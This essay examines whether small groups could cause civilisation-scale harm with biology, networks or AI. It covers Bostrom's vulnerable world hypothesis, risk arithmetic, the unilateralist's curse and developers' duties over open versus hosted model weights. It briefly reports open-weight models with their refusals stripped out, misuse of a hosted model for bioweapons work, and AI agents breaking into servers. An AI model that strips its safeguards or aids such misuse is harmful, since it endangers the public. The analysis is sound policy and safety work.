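# Small groups, powerful technology and civilisation-scale harm: what developers are responsible for

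## What it means for a few people to endanger a civilisation

Building a nuclear weapon takes a state. For about a quarter of a century, scientists, philosophers and engineers have argued over whether a weapon that needs only knowledge and common materials, and so could be built without a state, is coming, and what to do if it is. Much of the argument concerns the developer, meaning the organisation or person that builds a technology and first decides who may use it. The feared users are small actors, meaning individuals or groups of at most a few hundred people, without a state's resources. If a few such people could wreck a civilisation, the developer's responsibility to everyone else would be more serious than ordinary product safety.

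The atomic bomb is the standard case of a weapon that stayed out of private hands, and the reason was the difficulty of making its fuel rather than secrecy about the basic science. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin just before Christmas 1938, and by late January Niels Bohr was telling American physicists about it at a conference in Washington, as Gosling (2010) relates in *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history. But only about one part in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a bomb can use, and it behaves chemically like the rest, so separating it is slow industrial work. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* gives the American project 130,000 workers at its peak and $2.2 billion of spending by the end of the war. Enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 63 per cent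 of the budget and three-quarters of the workers, according to PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* counts well over 600,000 people who contributed at some point. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also had scientists working on the problem, but none of these countries finished a bomb before the war ended.

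In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world with different physics, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Guarding uranium would not protect anyone in that world. In reality, he notes, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody believes that a group outside government has ever had one. He attributes this to luck, because the bomb happened to be hard to make.

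### Joy, Rees and Bostrom

Before Bostrom took up the idea, Bill Joy brought it to a wide public in a magazine essay. Joy was a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) added that knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials, might soon be enough for mass destruction. Joy was concerned with genetics, robotics and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. He noted that companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas government laboratories had developed most of the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. Some of his dates were too early. He thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything and perhaps copy themselves, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one.

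Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* three years later. His newspaper article on the book's theme, *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003), added that if millions of people each had a finger on the button, one person's mistake or irrational act would be enough. The book became famous for his estimate of the odds that present civilisation will survive the century, which a review in Issues in Science and Technology, *End of the world?*, quotes as "no better than fifty-fifty". The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called this "pretty much guesswork", which seems fair, and Rees had introduced the figure with "I think".

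Bostrom's own contribution was to specify how bad an outcome must be to count as the devastation of civilisation, and how easy it must be to cause before the world is in danger. He considers it an open question whether any future technology will make it that easy, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none will.

### Three scales of harm

Discussions of small actors easily confuse different scales of harm. Individuals and small cells have long been able to kill dozens of people with a bomb or a gun. Attacks that kill thousands are far rarer; the usual reference point is 11 September 2001, when nearly 3,000 people died. Civilisation-scale harm kills a large share of humanity or breaks the institutions people depend on. Bostrom sets the threshold at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade.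 With some eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths, or 400,000 times the toll of 11 September.

Even a severe pandemic may fall well short of Bostrom's threshold. Rees made a public bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning no later than the end of 2020. The Harvard cognitive scientist Steven Pinker took the other side. In their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, Rees (2021) called Covid-19 far more devastating than the event he had envisaged. The pandemic still came nowhere near Bostrom's threshold.

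The distinction matters because evidence about harm at one scale is of little use in judging the others. Small groups have killed dozens of people many times, but this does not show that they could kill a billion. Nor does the absence of any attack that killed a billion show that a city is safe from one that would kill thousands. The scales are still connected, because repeated local harm could add up to a breakdown of institutions. Rees doubted in 2003 that a world of private doomsday machines could ever come about, since it might be too unstable to reach. Long before that point, he expected, millions of people would be able to cause events as bad as the worst terrorism of the day. He thought society might corrode and slip backwards if such events kept happening and everyone knew that nobody could prevent them.

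Whether a single group could endanger civilisation with a single act is a separate question, which Bostrom illustrates with two imaginary cases. In one, five semi-skilled people work for a year and produce a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. That would be dreadful, but most cities would probably escape, and civilisation might well carry on. In the other, the same five people spend a year producing a biological agent that kills billions after release at a single point. The number of people, their skill and the time are the same in both cases, but only the biological agent spreads after it is released.

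### Why biology and computer networks dominate the discussion

Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a pathogen copies itself in each person it infects, and malicious software can copy itself from machine to machine. A small group that releases either can therefore cause harm far out of proportion to its size. Self-replication, which Joy called an amplifier, removes the need for hundreds of warheads and the means to deliver them, and that need is largely why nuclear war is limited to states.

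Rees also worries that biotechnology is small in scale and "dual-use", meaning that the same tools serve medicine and weapons. A nuclear programme needs elaborate special-purpose equipment that is hard to hide, so an inspector looking for a secret biological weapons programme has much less to look for. As Rees and Pinker recount, the first draft of the human genome came out of an international project with a $3 billion budget, and twenty years later reading a person's genome cost less than $1,000. Scientists had also learned to synthesise genes and even simple genomes from scratch, and many hundreds of laboratories were studying and modifying dangerous pathogens. None of these developments amounts to a weapon, and cheap sequencing is mostly good news for patients. A fall in the price of one step also does not show that the others have become easier.

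Networks are a different case, because software does not infect people. Joy, who had spent much of his career on computer networking, thought in 2000 that runaway copying in a network was mostly a nuisance, which at worst disabled a machine or took down a network or a service. Hospitals, banks and power companies have since come to depend on such services, so losing them could now do more harm. If a cyberattack ever caused civilisation-scale harm, it would presumably do so by breaking institutions, which would then lead to deaths.

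A pathogen's spread also deters many potential attackers, because nobody can predict where it will go once released. Rees and Pinker think that governments, and terrorist groups with specific aims, will always hesitate for that reason. They fear instead the loner with biological expertise who does not care who becomes infected, or how many.

### AI models, and why nobody can recall a published copy

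Artificial intelligence matters here mainly as a source of skill. If a lack of expertise is what keeps a malicious person from causing a catastrophe, then a machine that supplies expertise on request is directly relevant to Joy's fear about knowledge.

In this report, an AI model is a computer program that has learned from a vast number of examples to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they contain what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model.

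Developers let people use their models in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model, stay on the provider's computers. Users send requests over the internet, and the provider can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone may download them, run the model privately and alter it. Open models tend to be cheaper and easier to adapt, which is much of their appeal.

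Safeguards are the measures that a developer takes against harmful use. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also filter what goes in and comes out, or have staff investigate suspicious accounts. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported accounts. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic could discover this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. A developer that releases a model's weights openly cannot see what people do with their copies.

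The developer of an open-weight model cannot count on its trained refusals, since whoever holds the weights can change them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, said that every open-weight model has a version with the refusals removed. His company sells protection against such risks and he may be exaggerating, but a search of Hugging Face, the main public library of these models, found more than 8,000 entries under the usual name for the altered versions. People also get past the safeguards on hosted models, but the provider can fix the weakness for all users at once or shut the service down.

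A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Weights are a computer file that is easy to copy, and once strangers have saved it on their own machines, deleting the original leaves their copies in place. The developer can release a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Joy made the same point about ideas, which people can copy freely and which, unlike uranium, nobody has to mine or refine. The release decision is the developer's choice of who gets a technology, when, in what form and under what conditions. A company that withholds weights today can still publish them next year, but it cannot undo publication. Hosting the model does not fully prevent this loss of control, since a thief who copied the weights would put the developer in the same position.

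### Where the positions part

People take four positions on a developer's decision to release a powerful technology. Some hold that capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from a few well-resourced holders to many people, raises the stakes of every release, because each one may increase the number of people who could do irreparable harm. Others hold that developers must foresee and prevent misuse, since they know the technology best and make the first choice about it. A third group holds that developers share responsibility with the person who does the harm, the regulator who could have prevented it and everyone else involved. A fourth group thinks wide access is safer than control by a few, because defenders need good tools as much as attackers do and a monopoly on a powerful technology is itself a danger.

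A person might agree that the stakes are rising and still think that governments, not companies, should carry the burden. But much of the disagreement is about facts, starting with whether small groups are becoming more destructive at all. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, wrote that he had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes. This is a strong challenge for guns and hacking, where incidents are plentiful, but a weaker one for engineered pandemics, where the series would be flat until the first disaster.

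Pinker argues that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. He adds that elaborate plots tend to collapse through accident, incompetence, betrayal or surveillance. Rees accepts that any given plotter will probably fail, but replies that one success is too many if the damage cascades around the world. Their bet was unlikely to settle the disagreement, because both would expect a long quiet period if such events are very rare. As of June 2021 they had not agreed who had won, since they could not rule out that Covid-19 had come from a laboratory.

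Researchers also disagree about how much AI adds to the danger. They use "uplift" to mean how much a given tool increases a person's chance of completing a task, and "marginal risk" to mean the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model may add almost nothing if it only repeats what is in any library, but a great deal if it guides beginners past the points where beginners fail.

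It is also unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that these models "broaden defensive capability" and help people find and fix weaknesses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have a commercial interest in the question. The signatories could cite a recent case in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. The safeguards on leading hosted models blocked some of the investigators' work as a suspected attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

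A developer that holds back a capability may only delay others' access to it if they can get about the same capability another way, such as from a rival's model or a stolen copy. The Chinese company Moonshot says that its open-weight model Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but outperforms some leading closed models on certain tasks. How long such a delay lasts, and whether defenders can make good use of it, will vary by technology.

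## The case that spreading capability raises the stakes of every release

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but if someone does, it can't be put back, because people cannot "un-invent" things. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. He means that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and governing itself.

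The hypothesis also covers arms races between states and damage that builds up from millions of small acts, as with climate change. The version about small actors is called "easy nukes", after the imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. This version has four premises, and a reader can accept some without the others.

### The four premises of "easy nukes"

The argument starts from a technology that is both very destructive and easy to use. For Bostrom, the more destructive each attack is, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilisation. An attack that could kill billions, as with his imaginary pathogen, need only be moderately easy, but one that destroys a single city has to be very easy, because hundreds must succeed before civilisation falls. Someone who could build a hydrogen bomb at home would still struggle to deliver bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught,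 so Bostrom finds it much more plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy one city.

He then assumes that preventive policing stays weak. No state can watch its people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the group's actions. Global governance is also weak, with no reliable way of getting every country to act together, so a small group that one country would stop may be able to work in another.

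The last premise is that a few people would use the technology whatever the cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual", and they can be very rare. He argues that human character and circumstances vary so much that, for any act, however cruel or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it. They might do it out of hatred, revenge or delusion, as part of an extortion plot, or just to see what would happen.

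If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows mostly from the number of people involved. If enough people have a destructive capability, some of them will belong to the residual. Civilisation could still survive, because the danger can pass if somebody develops an affordable defence. Bostrom also thinks that much stronger policing and global governance could hold it off, though the surveillance this would require is open to serious objections.

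### Hanson's doubts, and the premise that matters most

Hanson's complaint that nobody has shown him a data series of growing harm by small groups has some support from people who have looked for one. His post on Overcoming Bias quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. It also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written with Bostrom and so is unlikely to be hostile to his view. Sandberg plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

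Hanson's second worry draws on the legal saying that bad cases make bad law. Bostrom imagines extreme scenarios in which more governance would save the world, but other people could imagine equally extreme ones in which too much governance ruins it, and weighing these unlikely disasters against each other is very hard. Bostrom omits most of the drawbacks of stronger governance because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance should also look for new drawbacks.

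Three of the four premises are fairly safe. Few people would deny that policing is imperfect or that countries often fail to cooperate. The premise about global governance also matters less here than it would in an arms race, since small actors would have nowhere to operate if every state could police its own territory. The premise about motive requires only a handful of the world's eight billion people, although the size of that handful matters a great deal.

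The remaining premise, about the technology itself, matters most to the argument and has the least evidence behind it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, immensely destructive procedures that governments could hardly control. He thinks much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk depends on whether any exist. The rival view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are.

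Nielsen argues against relying too heavily on past trends. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry, but his experience was with a different kind of explosion. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium dust, each grain with a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there. But once its inhabitants understood enough chemistry, any of them could make a little oxygen and a strong spark, and start a fire that consumed both the sand and the air.

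The example shows that a civilisation could be close to such a danger without suspecting it, but gives no reason to think that ours is. No data could refute an argument from what people might not know, so Hanson can reasonably ask for more than a thought experiment. The flat record he points to should probably lower anyone's estimate of the chance that the danger is close.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes a "tech tree", a map that would show where the dangerous technologies lie before anyone reaches them. But a good map would also help anyone who wanted to reach them. Nielsen suspects that for some recipes for ruin, knowing what to look for is almost enough.

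### The arithmetic of rare intentions

The large-numbers step can be written as a formula:

expected successes a year = people able × yearly chance that each tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose that 30,000 people in the world can carry out some catastrophic attack, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. The expected number of successes is 30,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1, or 0.003 a year, which is about one every 330 years. The chance of at least one success over a longer period is 1 − e^(−rate × years), where rate is the expected number of successes a year and e is about 2.718. Over 30 years, the chance is about 9 per cent.

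Now suppose the technology spreads until 3 million people have the capability, and nothing else changes. The rate rises to 0.3 successes a year, or about one every three years. The chance of getting through 30 years without one is roughly 1 in 8,000. Nobody in the example has become more malicious or more competent. Any particular person still has only a one-in-ten-million chance of succeeding in a given year, which is far too small to detect by watching individuals.

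The physician John Sotos had already built much the same reasoning into a model of how long technological civilisations last. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), E is the number of people able to end a civilisation and P is the yearly chance that each of them does so. The civilisation's chance of surviving y years is then (1 − P) raised to the power E × y. The median survival time, by which half of such civilisations would be gone, is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

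Sotos assumes that every attempt succeeds. With the invented numbers above, 30,000 capable people would give a median of about 23 years, and 3 million would give about 12 weeks. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the medians become 230 years and a little over two years. The medians therefore depend heavily on how often attempts fail, so Pinker's optimism about botched plots is relevant here.

Sotos based E on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and arrived at a median lifespan of decades to centuries for human civilisation, even on hopeful assumptions about how people behave. The estimate is shaky because publishing a biology paper is much easier than ending a civilisation, and nobody knows what fraction of the people who can do the first could also do the second. A rough figure may still be enough for his wider purpose, which was to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other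 civilisations.

Both calculations treat each person's decision as independent of everyone else's, but real killers copy one another. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common from the 1990s, though no change in technology explains the shift. Attempts may therefore come in clusters, with long quiet periods in between. Bostrom expects that once somebody has carried out an attack, the idea will be on people's minds everywhere.

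The calculations also hold the rates constant for decades. Governments would surely react to a first attack, or even a near miss, by restricting materials or stockpiling vaccines, which would lower the rate. But the number of people able to carry out an attack may keep rising every year, pushing the rate up. Nielsen adds that how dangerous a pathogen is depends on how well people's immune systems can already deal with it, so the same recipe might be ruinous in one decade and fairly harmless in another.

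"Near certainty" is the right conclusion only for someone who knows the rate. Suppose you think the true rate is equally likely to be 0.6 attacks a year or, if no such attack is possible, zero. Your average is still 0.3, but your chance of seeing at least one attack in 30 years is about 50 per cent, since in half the cases nothing can ever happen. A large number of people therefore does not remove doubt about whether the technology can exist at all. Even so, a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe would be intolerable, and a sceptic would have to be very confident that such attacks are impossible to bring it down to a level that anyone would accept for an aircraft or a dam.

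### Ability and motive

The argument so far assumes that everyone able to cause mass harm is equally likely to try. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei thinks this assumption overstates the danger today and may understate it later. Killing on a large scale takes both ability and motive, and one person has seldom had both. Somebody who could release a plague is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a stable personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Such people rarely want to kill strangers for no benefit to themselves. A disturbed loner who does want to kill can carry out a school shooting but probably cannot make a pathogen.

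Other people who study the risk agree that the overlap between the desire to do such harm and the ability to do it is small. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, the founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, who thinks the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. He said that most people do not want to commit it, and "they're busy". The few who do want to rarely have deep biological expertise. There are exceptions, and Amodei mentions Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks.

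Amodei fears that AI will supply the missing skill. He is less worried about a model that recites facts than about one that guides an average person through a long and difficult process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. The people who gained the ability this way would differ from the experts who have it now, because they would include angry and unstable people whom the need for years of training has so far kept out.

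Suppose that nearly all of the 3 million capable people in the earlier example are newcomers, and that they are ten times as likely to try as the experts, so that one in 100,000 tries each year. The expected number of successes is then 3,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1, or 3 a year instead of 0.3, and the chance of at least one success within the first year is 95 per cent. The original 30,000 experts still contribute 0.003 a year, a negligible part of the total.

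The factor of ten is as invented as the other numbers, and the calculation also assumes, generously, that newcomers succeed as often as experts. If they succeeded one time in a hundred even with AI's help, the rate would fall back to 0.3. Experiments are needed to find out how far AI closes that gap. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use nearly the same formula for terrorism, but replace the number of people with the severity of each attack. They judge that AI-assisted planning is likely to raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. They are less sure about severity, because the physical work of an attack remains hard. They judge the direction of change but not its size, and their judgement holds only if violent groups get hold of capable enough systems.

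Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people may simply not use the capability. A biological attack could well infect the attacker, cannot easily single out particular victims, and does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. It might also take months of patience, which most disturbed individuals lack. He accepts all this and thinks an attack probably would not come as soon as one became widely possible. But he calls this lack of motive and patience "very flimsy protection", since motives can change for no reason and some terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September, do put in long and careful work. He thinks the risk of a major attack is serious when added up over millions of people and a few years. Amodei also runs a company that sells hosted access to its models, and his argument favours that business model, though this does not make the argument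 wrong.

Another objection is that there is evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which counts against the claim that capable people seldom want to kill. Amodei answers that the known cases are a biased sample, because only capable people can carry out a difficult attack. If 1,000 people want to commit such an attack and only 50 have the training for it, every successful attacker will come from the 50. A researcher who studied only the successes would conclude that terrorists are highly trained. The other 950 would be missing from the sample until something gave them the ability. Amodei predicts that they would then begin to attack, as people of ordinary ability already do in crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings.

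This answer is good where the evidence concerns people who carried out difficult attacks, but weaker where it concerns everyone who joined a violent group, since joining takes no particular skill. Terrorist organisations may also pick educated recruits from a larger pool of volunteers, which would fit Amodei's view. If educated people were as willing to kill as anyone else, the newcomers would be no more likely to try than the experts, and the rate with 3 million people able would be 0.3 a year instead of 3. That is still a hundred times the starting rate, so the case for caution does not depend on Amodei's point about motive, though that point strengthens it.

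### Why release is the critical moment

A developer can influence how many people are able to commit mass murder, though not how many want to, and it has the most influence when it makes the release decision. Suppose a developer misjudges a technology, and its release raises the number of people able to commit mass murder from 30,000 to 3 million. If the developer hosts the technology, notices the mistake and withdraws access after a year, the expected number of successful attacks is about 0.3, with roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one. If it has published the technology, it can't undo the same mistake, so the yearly rate stays the same and the expected number reaches 9 after 30 years.

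Bostrom would rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order than let anyone buy a machine to make it at home, because the companies could still turn a customer away.

The calculation makes the case for caution look stronger than it is, because it assumes that no substitute, such as a rival's product, would have given the same people the capability anyway, and that no defence appears in 30 years. Most releases, such as a better program for editing photographs, also give nobody a new way to kill anyone, so it is an exaggeration to claim that every release raises the stakes. The claim is more reasonable for technologies whose dangers the developer cannot yet assess, because a developer that cannot tell a moderately harmful technology from a catastrophic one takes some risk with each release.

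When several developers hold the same technology, any one of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this is a problem even if they all mean well. Suppose that ten developers have each built a technology that would do more harm than good if released. Each assesses it independently and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one releases it. With twenty developers, that chance rises to about 64 per cent. In general, for N developers who each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

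Bostrom and colleagues derive p from a simple model in which each developer's estimate of a release's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. A developer goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. When the true value is negative, p is the chance that the error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. If the harm is as large as the typical error (one standard deviation), p is about 16 per cent, and with only four developers the chance of a release is already about a half. The average of the estimates may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic developer decides whether the release happens. A similar effect occurs in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

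One historical case that Bostrom and colleagues discuss is the Australian rabbit. In the middle of the nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to the country, and almost none had. In 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, brought in a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Another case is the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each kept it secret. The staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was harmful. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to tell whether the magazine was wrong.

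The figure of 40 per cent assumes that the ten developers make their mistakes independently. But AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and often run similar tests, so they will tend to be wrong together. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a release would stay at 5 per cent however many developers there were. The real chance is presumably somewhere between the two figures. The model also leaves out incentives. A developer that stands to earn billions from a release, or fears that a rival will go first, may well have more than a 5 per cent chance of persuading itself that the release is safe.

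Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy, under which anyone who could act alone should be less ready to do so than their own judgement suggests. In one version, each party estimates the value of the release on the supposition that everyone else has assessed it and decided against it. Under their assumptions, a sole decision-maker should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. If two parties could act, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations, and if four could act, at least one standard deviation.

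The parties could also share what they know before anyone acts, but this is hard when the information is itself dangerous. Bostrom imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering the easy bomb. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the knowledge to more people.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. People who acted against the consensus have often been right, and when a release is beneficial, it helps that a single bold developer is enough. That is a fair reason not to apply the principle to everything. It has less force where one mistake could be both irreversible and enormous, because people could recover from most past decisions, so a good average over them is little evidence about mistakes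 of that kind.

Giving each developer a veto would not solve the problem either, because the chance of a mistaken veto also grows with the number of developers. If any one of ten developers could block a release, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a beneficial technology dangerous, there would be a 40 per cent chance that it was blocked.

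## The case that developers must foresee and prevent misuse

The fact that a release lets more people commit mass murder does not by itself show that the developer must do anything about it. The developer does not want anyone to die and will probably never meet the would-be killer. People who think developers must prevent misuse therefore begin by distinguishing two meanings of "responsible".

Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, calls parents' responsibility for a child's safety prospective and a driver's responsibility for running someone over retrospective. Prospective responsibility is a duty to prevent a harm that has not yet happened, and retrospective responsibility is blame or liability for one that has. The two are connected, because people often earn blame by neglecting a duty they already had. But someone can have the duty and never do wrong.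 A pharmacist has a duty to strangers to keep the morphine locked away. If a thief breaks into a sound cabinet, the pharmacist has fulfilled that duty and the thief is the wrongdoer.

Ehni imagines a biologist who publishes an article on basic research, describing in detail how it might make a bacterium more harmful, and months later somebody uses the article in an attack. Ehni writes that the biologist may have left a pile of stones lying around, which is different from handing someone a stone and offering money for a broken window. Leaving stones around is usually harmless. But if people nearby are looking for stones to throw, and the biologist should have known it, Ehni thinks the biologist may have been negligent and bears a low degree of moral responsibility. People dispute whether the attacker's free choice cancels even that responsibility, but the duty to take care beforehand does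 not depend on the answer. Ehni thinks that even a low degree of responsibility for a fatal outcome could be the basis for strict duties.

### Where the duty comes from

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, starts from rules that apply to everyone. People are reckless when they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent when they create one that they should have noticed but didn't. Her example is someone who sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush. He was negligent if he never thought about how to control the fire, and reckless if he saw the danger and went ahead anyway. Either way, he is responsible for the damage to his neighbours' land, even though he only wanted to clear his own.

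A developer that never considers who might misuse its product is like the negligent farmer. One that finds a serious danger in its own tests and releases the product without safeguards is reckless, unless the benefits justify the risk. Risking other people's lives is sometimes right. Heather Douglas contrasts a driver who speeds through a city to get an injured person to hospital with one who does it for fun.

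Negligence covers only dangers that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Heather Douglas thinks this standard may be easier to apply to scientists than to the general public, because scientists constantly discuss the implications of their work, and anyone can look up what worried their colleagues at the time. People in AI have also been publishing warnings about biological misuse for years, so a company that builds a leading model, unlike the maker of a photo editor, could hardly claim that the idea had never come up.

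Developers' special knowledge is another reason to hold them responsible. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb in 1945, physicists on the project worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Hans Bethe worked through the physics and found that it was impossible. Heather Douglas points out that only scientists immersed in the project could have thought of the danger and ruled it out. AI companies likewise test models that nobody outside the company has seen. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) observe that even where the law requires a company to manage the risks of its AI systems, only the company can do the work. They also report a survey in which 272 experts on AI risk gave the most responsibility for addressing these risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other governing bodies,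 though such a survey cannot establish a moral duty.

A duty to prevent harm also depends on being able to do something about it without an unfair burden. Someone who can pull a child out of a shallow pond and only get their shoes wet has a stronger duty than someone who would have to dive into a flooded river. Developers can often screen customers, keep a dangerous function on their own computers or test for another month, and these steps may cost little compared with what they spent on building the technology. *Taking due care* (Kuhlau and colleagues, 2008) assessed six proposed duties for biologists and concluded that they could not reasonably be responsible for preventing bioterrorism or responding to it. It found it more reasonable to expect them to consider the harm their research might do, protect access to sensitive materials and knowledge, and report worrying activities.

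Kuhlau and colleagues limit the responsibility to harm that is foreseeable and "highly probable". That seems fair to a biologist with a small laboratory and no security staff. But the same limit would excuse a large developer from thinking about any unlikely catastrophe, however big, and unlikely events deserve attention mainly when the harm would be civilisation-scale.

Profit is the weakest of the four grounds on its own. A hobbyist who would publish a deadly recipe for free has the same duty not to publish it as a company that would sell it. But profit does affect how much prevention others can reasonably demand. When a developer earns money from a release and strangers bear the danger, it is fair to expect the developer to spend some of that money on reducing the danger, just as a quarry owner is expected to pay for a fence.

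Some scientists have rejected any duty to foresee and prevent misuse. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate, argued in 1947 that science needs complete freedom, which would leave politicians and others to worry about the consequences. A company could likewise argue that its job is to build products and the government's job is to police them. Heather Douglas replies by comparing scientists with defence lawyers. Most people should report a crime they know of, but defence lawyers can be excused from reporting a client's past crimes because police and prosecutors have the job of uncovering them. Nobody has the equivalent job in science, and anyone who took it on would need authority over researchers at every stage of their work, which would end the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect. The same reply applies to a company that wants neither close regulation nor a duty to foresee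 misuse.

### One chance in ten thousand

Suppose a developer estimates that a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or 100. This is an average over many such releases, and by far the most likely result of any one release is that nobody dies.

Someone who weighs harms against benefits would compare the 100 deaths with the good the release does. In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas sets out the method with an invented flu experiment. The experiment has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected gain is 2,500 lives and the expected loss is 5,000, so the scientist should not go ahead, even though the vaccine is ten times as likely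 as the attack.

By the same method, the developer should go ahead if the release would save 300 lives on average, perhaps through faster medical research, and hold back if it would save only 40. It should also consider safeguards. One that halves the chance of an attack would prevent 50 of the 100 expected deaths. American agencies value each death prevented at roughly $10 million, so that safeguard is worth up to $500 million. A developer can therefore owe the public expensive precautions even if it gives catastrophes no special weight.

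Someone applying a duty of care would judge the developer by its conduct. If a month of testing and some customer screening would have removed most of the risk, skipping them was negligent, even if the release saved 300 lives or no attack ever came. But a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution may be entitled to go ahead with a small risk remaining. Courts have their own version of this test.

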